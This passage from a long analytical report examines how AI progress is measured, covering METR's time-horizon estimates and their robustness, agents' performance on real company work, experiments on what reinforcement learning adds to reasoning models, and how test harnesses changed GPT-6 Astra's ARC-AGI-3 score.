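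The ranking of the two jumps could depend on how the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes is counted. In a rough calculation that counts it for nothing, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 keeps only the part from 9 seconds to 2 minutes, or 3.7 doublings, and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 keeps only the part from 30 to 214 minutes, or 2.8 doublings. The earlier jump is then larger, whereas the later one was larger on METR's January estimates. Counting the flat stretch for nothing is too harsh, and the figure for GPT-3 comes from the older tasks. Still, it seems unwise to rank the two jumps by their horizon ratios (36-fold and 25-fold on METR's first estimates) when a modest correction can reverse the order.

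The flat stretch explains at most part of the speed-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour, and twelve months later Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. All of that growth, a doubling every 3.2 months, was in the range where Fithian finds METR's scale sound. Under the seven-month trend, the horizon would have reached about three hours. The old trend could still barely fit these results, but only if Sonnet's true horizon was near the top of its uncertainty interval and Opus's was near the bottom.

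There was no sudden leap, either. In August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. That is a speed-up of around 50%. Greenblatt had thought that greatly expanding reinforcement learning might bring horizons of eight hours by then, and concluded that progress had involved no "very large jumps". METR's later figure of 89 days since 2024 is much shorter than either of Greenblatt's recent ones, which shows how unstable doubling times are over a year or two.

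The shape of the trend is more uncertain still. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible curves to the January 2026 data and found that they fit past results equally well but gave very different forecasts. Epoch AI's comparison of curves on METR's data favoured separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. This is therefore some evidence that the trend changed, but little evidence of exactly how. A reasonable reading is that horizons began doubling 1.5 to 2 times as fast as before around when reasoning models arrived, and that no single model caused the change.

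### Doubling times are firmer than horizons

The human task times behind the horizons are less reliable than the precise-looking figures suggest. When METR published its January 2026 estimates, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. According to Faisal, the human times for the November tasks are mostly estimates too.

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, published at the end of November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested how much this matters. METR treats each task's human time as a known quantity, the average of the successful attempts. The reanalysis accounted for the small number of attempts behind many averages, the failed attempts, and the tasks that no person had completed.

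| Change to the analysis | Effect on a model's horizon |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | intervals 14% wider |
| Count failed human attempts | horizon 28–47% longer |
| Shift all human times by the typical difference between people | horizon 2.3 times as long or as short |

In every variation, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, mostly because doubling times depend only on the ratios between horizons. If METR's experts were all twice as fast as a typical professional, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, but the ratios would be the same. Counting failures lengthens the horizons because people who give up on a task would usually have needed longer than those who finished. Averaging only the successful attempts therefore underestimates how long the task takes.

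The estimated doubling time would be too long if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks, so the newest models' horizons would be too low and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked for the unreleased METR data needed to test this.

Estimates of models' horizons have become less certain as METR has run out of tasks that are hard enough. METR's February progress report (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Of the 19 software tasks in the collection that were longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. With so few left, METR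 can rule out a horizon of three hours for Opus 4.6 but can barely distinguish 12 hours from 60, which is why the upper end of the model's interval is so high. Small decisions in the analysis also begin to matter. When METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake in the spring, its horizon estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones.

The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one. METR (2026) notes that its curve has only two parameters, the midpoint and the slope, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens and can cross 80% at a shorter length, so the model's reported 80% horizon may fall even though it got no worse at anything. METR calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought". *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons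 are off by about a factor of ten.

Cotra, who works at METR, questions whether the idea of a horizon makes sense for very long work. A school test of a hundred sums that take thirty seconds each lasts fifty minutes, but it isn't a fifty-minute problem. Similarly, a team may be able to divide many months-long projects into pieces that take days. A person debugging a program for an hour can't divide the work this way, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. If teams can easily divide large projects into short pieces, agents that can reliably do two weeks' work might soon manage projects of almost any size by handing pieces to each other.

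Cotra doubts that dividing up long projects will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. But some agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months, when measured horizons were around 12 hours. Those jobs had unusually exact specifications, so it was always clear what counted as finished. The same model can evidently have very different horizons for different kinds of work, and METR's figure describes one kind.

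### Tasks that need judgement

Almost all of METR's original tasks can be scored automatically, which developers also need for reinforcement learning. The November update added tasks where success is a matter of opinion. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

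The first result is less discouraging if human proposals also rarely meet the same standard, and most research ideas are dropped once colleagues have examined them. The second task gives a more informative comparison with people because the humans and the models did the same job.

Models are nonetheless getting better at the design task. METR rated designs from the best models of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar", and it rates those from Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is a little hard to reconcile with the finding that none was useful, but presumably a design can come close to the standard without being one that METR would choose to run. The change in ratings over the year shows that judgement has improved as well as coding.

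Nobody can yet estimate a doubling time for that improvement, because there are few such tasks, people have to score every answer, and ratings such as "below the bar" have no natural units. Matt Putz of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. Almost all the evidence for exponential progress therefore comes from the kind of task on which progress is easiest to achieve.

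### Work inside the AI companies

OpenAI has begun to measure its agents on the work that its researchers give them, and published the results in *Research acceleration* on 18 November 2026. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed about 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

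Whether a computer can check the work doesn't fully explain that last contrast. Inference code can be tested for correctness and speed, so it should be well suited to reinforcement learning, yet agents fail at most of the complex tasks. They are good at monitoring training runs, which seems to depend more on experience. The complexity of the surrounding system may matter as much as how easily the result can be checked.

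In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to argue that METR's chart gives a badly inflated impression. Naam compares the 80% horizon inside each company, meaning the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, with the horizon METR's benchmark implies. On real work, the horizon is about nine minutes at Google and 12 to 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark implies horizons 41 times as long for Google's models and 33 times as long for OpenAI's, or roughly six to nine hours.

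Naam is right that there is a gap, but its size is doubtful. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons in this comparison from the models' ECI scores; METR did not measure them. They are also horizons at 80% success, the least reliable figure METR's method produces.

Naam also lists the objection that some of the tasks people give to agents may be impossible. Employees hand over bugs that nobody can reproduce and experiments that were never going to work. If a quarter of all requests were like that, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length. METR has less of this problem because it removes broken tasks from its collection.

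The 50% horizon gives a fairer comparison. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon on real work is probably two to three hours. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week. If OpenAI's agents were about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark horizon is still 13 to 20 times as long as the horizon on real work.

Much of the remaining gap could come from whose time is measured. METR mostly times people who have never seen the code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers on some of METR's own programming jobs. A job that takes an OpenAI employee two to four hours might then take a newcomer 10 to 72 hours, a range that includes a working week. If OpenAI's task lengths refer to its own staff's time, the benchmark and the internal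 data may not contradict each other.

The gap would still matter, because employers want to know how an agent compares with the people already doing the job, who know the code. If a model does work that would take a capable newcomer a week, it may save an experienced colleague only an afternoon.

### Programmers with and without AI

A horizon also describes an agent working alone, whereas most programmers work alongside one. The best-known controlled test of programmers working with AI is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, for each task. Developers took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed that it had made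 them 20% faster.

The developers' familiarity with their projects probably made the AI less useful to them, as it does in OpenAI's internal data. They had little to learn from a model about code they had maintained for years, and they had to spend time writing instructions, waiting, and checking the results. The trial is weaker evidence about programmers working on unfamiliar projects, and the models it tested had time horizons of an hour or less.

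METR repeated the experiment with newer tools in late 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges included a slight slowdown. METR considered the estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because by then many developers did not want to give up AI for half of their tasks. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

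Taken at face value, the change from 19% slower to 18% faster means that the time a task took with AI, relative to the time without it, fell by about 31%. Over roughly the same months, the best models' horizons grew severalfold. The two measures track different things, so there is no reason to expect them to match. A developer who still has to read and approve every change cannot work many times faster just because the agent can attempt longer jobs. The gain grows much larger only when people trust the agent enough to stop checking most of its work, and a 50% success rate does not justify that trust.

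### Whether real work improves as fast as the tests

Models might perform worse on real work than on benchmarks but improve at the same pace on both, or the gap might widen as developers concentrate on tasks a computer can grade.

METR looked for the second pattern in its original study. Its researchers rated their tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals or an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, but their success on those was rising about as fast as on the less messy ones. This is encouraging evidence that the gains carry over to real work, though even METR's messiest tasks could be scored automatically, and the study predates most of the expansion of reinforcement learning.

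Naam reports the opposite for 2026. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own staff's tasks grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. The data cover four months at one company, and the mix of tasks may well have changed, because people tend to give an agent harder jobs once it has handled the easy ones. If OpenAI's researchers did that, the measured horizon would understate how much the agents improved. Some of those researchers were spending as much as $23,000 a day on agents, according to Udinmwen, which suggests they found the agents worth using well before the agents became reliable.

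Benchmark gains seem to carry over to real work substantially but not completely. They carry over best to well-specified software work, where agents now finish jobs that were far beyond any model of 2024, and least to work where someone has to decide what is worth doing. For everyday work in a company's own code, a horizon ten or twenty times shorter than METR's headline figure is a better guide to what an agent can do unaided. At the current doubling rate, a gap of that size equals about a year to sixteen months of progress, if performance on real work improves as quickly as on the benchmark. The data from OpenAI give some reason to doubt that it does.

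## Experiments that separate reasoning training from other causes

A reasoning model can outscore an older model because of its reasoning training, its longer answers, or the better pre-trained model it started from. Launch scores and time horizons combine the effects of all three. To separate them, researchers have estimated how much extra training computation would produce the same gains, given older models extra attempts, and compared models before and after reinforcement learning.

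### The gain in terms of training computation

Before reasoning models, benchmark scores rose fairly predictably as developers put more computation into pre-training. In 2025 Epoch AI used that pattern to estimate how many times more computation OpenAI would have needed to bring GPT-4o up to o1's score without reasoning training, a ratio it calls the compute-equivalent gain.

Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their training computation. It then used the curve to estimate how much training computation would match o1's score, and divided that by the amount used for GPT-4o.

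On GPQA Diamond, for example, OpenAI measured GPT-4o at 51% and o1 at 77%, a gain of 1.17 in log-odds. If each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.2 to the log-odds (an invented figure), matching o1 would take 10^(1.17 / 1.2), or about 9 times GPT-4o's computation. With a gain of 0.8 per tenfold increase, it would take 29 times, and with a gain of 2, less than 4 times. The answer depends heavily on the slope of a curve that Epoch AI had to fit to a small number of models.

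Epoch AI estimates that o1's compute-equivalent gain on GPQA Diamond is about 9. It also estimated gains on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME, and for Anthropic's step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates range from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Gains were sometimes much larger in mathematics than in science. With its largest token allowance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had four times the compute-equivalent gain on the mock AIME that it had on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training probably added less than 20% to OpenAI's training computation, far less than it would otherwise have taken to match the gains on these tests.

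According to Epoch AI, a tenfold gain is plausibly larger than the gain from either the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, or mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Some earlier improvements made after pre-training were about as large, but they often helped on only a few kinds of task. Reasoning helped more widely. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on only about a tenth of the benchmarks where it could compare pairs of models. Most benchmarks consist of closed questions with checkable answers, which suit reasoning models, so the comparison with the Transformer may not hold for other kinds of work.

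### Which model is the right comparison?

The calculation assumes that the two models in a pair differ only in their reasoning. Epoch AI considers GPT-4o the likely predecessor of o1, but says OpenAI may well have built o3 on GPT-4.1. In that case, some of o3's lead over GPT-4o would come from a better underlying model.

Comparing o3 with GPT-4o exaggerates what reasoning adds to a given model, because GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, made about half of the same gain on the 2025 AIME. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a 2025 Microsoft study by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, measured GPT-4o at 7% on that test, and OpenAI reported 46% for GPT-4.1 and 89% for o3. In log-odds, the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 is 2.4 and the step from GPT-4.1 to o3 is 2.3. Reasoning research could still deserve more than half the credit, because OpenAI may have used text from its reasoning models to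 train GPT-4.1.

Another error probably works in the opposite direction. Later GPT models had better training methods as well as more computation, but the fitted curve attributes all of the improvement to computation. This makes the curve too steep, which lowers the estimated compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may be too low for this reason.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the best model for separating the effect of reasoning training from that of longer answers, because users can switch its extended thinking on or off. Epoch AI assumed that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, and measured the gain in both modes. Training and extended thinking contributed about equally. Their effects multiply, so each would account for a factor of about 3 in a tenfold total gain.

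This division is also rough, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off. The half of the gain that Epoch AI assigns to training therefore includes some benefit from longer answers. Turning extended thinking on multiplied the token count by a further 10 to 20.

### Giving an older model more attempts

If reasoning models did better only because they write longer answers, an older model should catch up when given as much computing per question. Balachandran and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o up to 256 attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. This is equivalent to having a checker that always picks out a correct answer when there is one.

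Extra attempts raised GPT-4o's score from 42% to 95%, nearly as high as o1's, on easy route-planning problems, where the task is to find the shortest tour through a set of points. They made no significant difference on hard ones. On the 2025 AIME, each doubling of the number of attempts added about the same number of points to GPT-4o's score.

The study also tested nine models on eight tasks with five attempts each. The table compares GPT-4o with the best reasoning model on two of the tasks. In the logic puzzles, the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a long list is met.

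| Task | GPT-4o, average attempt | GPT-4o, best of five | Best reasoning model, average attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 48% | 74% | 78% |
| Logic puzzles | 13% | 35% | 96% |

GPT-4o's 74% on GPQA Diamond, with five attempts per question, is no better than random guessing. The questions have four options, so five random guesses include the right one 76% of the time (1 − 0.75^5). Balachandran and colleagues take the small gap between GPT-4o and the best reasoning models as a sign that a conventional model could nearly match them if it learned to recognise its own best answer, but a score at chance level is not evidence of hidden ability in science.

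The other results are more informative, since guessing won't find the shortest tour or solve a large logic puzzle. On easy route problems, GPT-4o could evidently produce the right answer and needed only more attempts. On the logic puzzles, it fell 61 points short even with a perfect checker. Such a checker is realistic for these puzzles, because a program can test any proposed solution almost instantly.

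For most questions, a perfect checker would need the correct answer in advance. A realistic alternative is to have the model answer each question many times and take the most common answer. With 64 answers per question, this method brought GPT-4o to only 13% on the 2024 AIME, while o1 scored 74% with a single attempt. Extra computing without reasoning training therefore explains very little of o1's lead.

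Reasoning models also gain less from extra computation as problems become harder. The route problems had eight levels of difficulty. Up to about the sixth level, reasoning models wrote longer answers as difficulty rose, but their accuracy fell faster than answer length grew. Beyond that level, their answers stopped getting longer. In calendar planning, by contrast, answers kept getting longer as the constraints tightened, and accuracy held up better.

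Answer length is also a poor measure of how good a model is. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other on the 2025 AIME, though R1 used at least five times as many tokens. An unusually long answer from a given model can mean that the model is struggling. A model's long answers tend to be for harder questions, so comparing them with its short ones would understate the benefit of reasoning at length.

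### New ability or greater reliability?

Reinforcement learning clearly raises the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem each time, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

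pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and a model has a 2% chance of solving each before reinforcement learning. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second, so its pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%. This makes it far more useful in everyday work. But with 256 attempts, the untrained model has a 99% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can still solve only the first.

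Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics models started as base models, fresh from pre-training, while the programming and image models had already had some further training. The versions with reinforcement learning led when k was small, but the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine points at k = 128.

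Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so Yue and colleagues read some of the base model's reasoning. Among the hardest AIME problems it had solved, they could judge six, and five had at least one sound solution. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's ability is bounded by the base model's. But distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised scores even at large k.

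Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that ordinary pass@k gives credit for right answers with wrong working. When they counted an attempt only if both were correct, the trained model outscored the base model at every k up to 1,024. The objection is fair for the AIME, where answers are short whole numbers that a model can reach by chance. But it doesn't explain Yue and colleagues' programming results, because a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. Wen and colleagues also used another language model to judge the working, although they checked its reliability by hand.

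### Experiments from 2026

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 120 AIME problems with two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

| Attempts allowed | 4 billion weights, before | 4 billion weights, after | 8 billion weights, before | 8 billion weights, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 27.3% | 42.6% |
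| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

For both sizes, one attempt after training was worth about four attempts before it, and the advantage had disappeared by 256 attempts.

To find the source of the smaller model's gain, Zhang and colleagues let the base model write the solution but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which happened about 4% of the time. This recovered 90% of the gain from training and nearly doubled the length of the solutions. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, was enough to recover 35% of the gain. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its accuracy by more than half, although the trained model often writes "Wait" itself. Training seems to have taught the model when to change its approach, and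 the base model could already do most of the rest of the reasoning.

The mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model alone. The trained model's choices are therefore useful even with many attempts, and its weak result there may be partly because its attempts are so similar. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not show that training created solutions the base model could never find.

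Tasks that require an agent to use tools show a similar trade-off. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models before and after all their post-training (everything developers do after pre-training). In a simulated online shop, post-training raised the share of tasks that Google's largest Gemma 4 model completed every time in 128 attempts from none to 26%, but it also raised the share the model never completed from 12% to 44%. The post-trained version's advantage over the pre-trained one also disappeared sooner in larger Gemma models. It lasted for all 128 attempts in the smallest model and about three in the largest.

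This is weaker evidence about reasoning models than it first appears, because Oh and colleagues switched off the thinking mode of every post-trained model that had one, and their comparison includes post-training other than reinforcement learning. They also gave the base models a more forgiving harness, though they found that the same harness made the post-trained models perform worse.

Longer training runs have produced the best evidence for new abilities. An earlier study, ProRL, argued that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model can't solve even with a great many attempts. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested this idea in a setting where they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch on an invented set of rules for rewriting strings of letters, then rewarded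 it only for reaching the right final letter. Answers had a length limit, and on the harder problems a solution that applied one rule at a time exceeded it.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so the model began to turn "bae" straight into "a". These combined steps became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook single steps at around 12,500, so a shorter experiment would have missed them. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in the smaller Qwen3 model when they trained it to simplify logic circuits.

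*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) also suggests that reinforcement learning can keep extending what a model can do, though each extension takes more training. In its formal logic tasks, the number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the proof's depth. The exponent ranged from 1.05 to 2.60, depending on how expressive the logic was, so doubling the depth took roughly two to six times as many steps.

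Standard reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing about problems on which every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. For each model, they then picked 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, trained it on a teacher model's worked solutions, and resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than in the starting models. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that a model can gain abilities from a stronger one, and suggests that reinforcement learning can build on those abilities.

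The two sides' results are compatible. Reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already does successfully on occasion. A short training run mostly makes rare successes common. In a longer run, the model can combine skills that have become reliable into methods it would almost never have produced before. The two sides disagree partly about whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new ability, and in mathematics it usually does.

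None of these experiments settles the question for the leading models, because they used models with at most about 35 billion weights and mostly short training. Zhang and colleagues used their smaller model after 460 training steps, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, though the steps differ in size.

Even if reinforcement learning improved only reliability, the gain would be large, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes per step can complete much longer tasks. Retrying the whole task helps little if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded.

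### How much depends on the underlying model

Reinforcement learning works better on a model that was better to begin with. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models of many sizes on human games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles. The models' ranking by how well they predicted human moves before reinforcement learning closely matched their ranking afterwards, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. The same pattern held for a mathematics model with a billion weights when its pre-training was varied from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

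The chess models also showed both effects at issue in the dispute over new abilities. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had given less than a 5% chance, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning can fail to teach even very simple combinations of steps when the base model is poor, because correct steps then lead to correct answers too rarely. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion weights needed a trillion tokens of pre-training before they began to link two facts without writing out the steps. It recommends including reasoning examples early in pre-training, which would make the distinction between a reasoning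 model and its base model even less clear.

No fixed percentage of o1's gain can therefore be attributed to reasoning training. The same training would have achieved less on GPT-3, and some of the benefit of a better base model appears only after reinforcement learning. As Shen and colleagues increased the total computation for their smallest chess model, the best share to devote to reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. If language models behave the same way, reasoning training became worthwhile in 2024 partly because pre-training was already so advanced.

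### What a higher score costs

Raising the reasoning effort usually raises the score, but each further point tends to take more computing than the last. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of computing, as GPT-4o's did on the 2025 AIME, going from 128 attempts to 256 adds no more than going from one to two. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher on Artificial Analysis' index at its highest setting than at its lowest, at ten times the cost per task.

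The compute-equivalent gain leaves this cost out. A developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone asks a question. Suppose that a non-reasoning model needs ten times the training computation to match a reasoning model. If the developer divides the increase evenly between a larger model and more text, the model is about three times as large and each answer costs about three times as much. The reasoning model needs at most 1.2 times the original training, but on Epoch AI's counts for Claude its answers are 20 to 60 times as long. The two approaches cost the same when

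10T + 3A = 1.2T + 20A

Here T is the cost of training the original model, and A is what that model would have cost to answer the same questions. Reasoning is cheaper until A reaches 0.52T, or 0.15T if answers are 60 times as long. Beyond that, a larger model would be cheaper if every question needed long reasoning, but most don't, and the developer can reserve the extra tokens for those that do.

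A gain that comes with more computing per question should count as a jump if the older model could not have reached the same score for the same money. By this standard, o1 was a jump over GPT-4o in competition mathematics. If o1's answers were longer by about the same factor as Claude's, one attempt by o1 used about as many tokens as 20 to 60 attempts by GPT-4o, and GPT-4o still scored far lower when its answer was chosen by a vote among 64 attempts. Because o1's tokens cost more, the same money would have bought GPT-4o more attempts, but voting was helping so little that this would probably not change the result.

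The smaller Qwen3 model is a less impressive case. Its score with four attempts before reinforcement learning matched its score with one attempt afterward, and the earlier answers were half as long. With a reliable checker, the model from before reinforcement learning could therefore get the same score using about twice as many tokens. Without one, the later model's advantage is much larger, because users cannot reliably tell which of the four answers is right.

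A model can score higher at a higher compute setting without having improved, so the extra points should not count as a jump in capability. For example, o1 reached 93% on the 2024 AIME with a larger budget that allowed 1,000 ranked attempts per problem. A fair comparison of two models therefore needs to include the cost per question beside each score, or test both models at several budgets.

How many times more computing a model needs can also matter less than the price. A physics calculation that might take a specialist a day cost about $2 with GPT-6 Astra, and it would still have been cheap if the model had needed ten times as much computing.

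## Retests, test software and leaked questions

Most of the gains described so far are based on a score that one organisation measured once, with one test harness and one set of questions. Other testers have since repeated some of these tests, changed the harness or written new questions. Some of the gains stayed almost as large, while others shrank by more than half.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

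When ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% (Buntz 2026, in the trade magazine *R&D World*). GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra with two harnesses and reports both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model select which notes to carry forward. The "Provider Adapter" uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense conversations that grow too long.

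Astra scored 62.7% in its best run with the standard harness, which cost $26,098, and 99.9% in its best run with the adapter, which cost $18,817. The table rounds these costs to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
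| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the comparable score for Astra is 62.7%. The change of harness accounts for 37 of the 92 points between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9%. The remaining 55 points are still a very large gain for two months. In log-odds the gain is 3.0, about the same as o1's over GPT-4o on the AIME. The comparison is loose because an ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency, not the share of correct answers.

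OpenAI had worked out in July why the harness mattered so much. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. This left Sol with its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated only a sixth as many tokens.

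Forgetting may also explain the odd costs in the table. More reasoning effort normally costs more, but with the standard harness, Astra's run at the highest setting cost little more than half as much as the one at medium. ARC Prize says this is because Astra finished the games in fewer moves at higher effort, which meant fewer calls to the model. With the adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference to the score.

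TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. On this test, keeping earlier work mattered more than thinking longer before each move. Reasoning training may still have helped, because Astra had that training whatever the setting, and the text it writes as it plays may well build up into a plan that the adapter then preserves.

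Each score comes from a single run, because ARC Prize does not average over several. The differences between 98.4% and 99.9% are therefore too small to show which effort setting is best. Repeating the runs would be expensive, since the eight in the table cost about $226,000 in total and each exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

The draft announcement OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches the adapter run at maximum effort, but the published version gave the higher score from the run at high effort. TNW, citing *Fortune*, adds that OpenAI changed five other figures after publication. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, so Astra's lead over it went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations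 vary by a few points with the version of the model, the harness and the run. That is true, and it is a good reason not to make much of leads of a few points.

### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize wants to compare models. Using the same simple harness for all of them makes each model's weaknesses easier to see and prevents companies from gaining an advantage through software built around their own products. When ARC Prize set up its verification scheme, it pointed out that the scores companies report are hard to compare because they differ in the choice of questions, the prompts and much else.

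OpenAI replies that the standard harness tests its models under a condition they were not trained for and customers rarely encounter. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning throughout a conversation, and both ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex run them that way. The human players who set the baseline could also remember what they had been planning. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its diagnosis seems right, because the adapter also made a large difference to a Google model.

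François Chollet, who created the benchmark, largely accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between companies, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". A more specific complaint about the July scores was that ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface without features that Anthropic's interface already had, which would have put Sol at a disadvantage against Opus 5.

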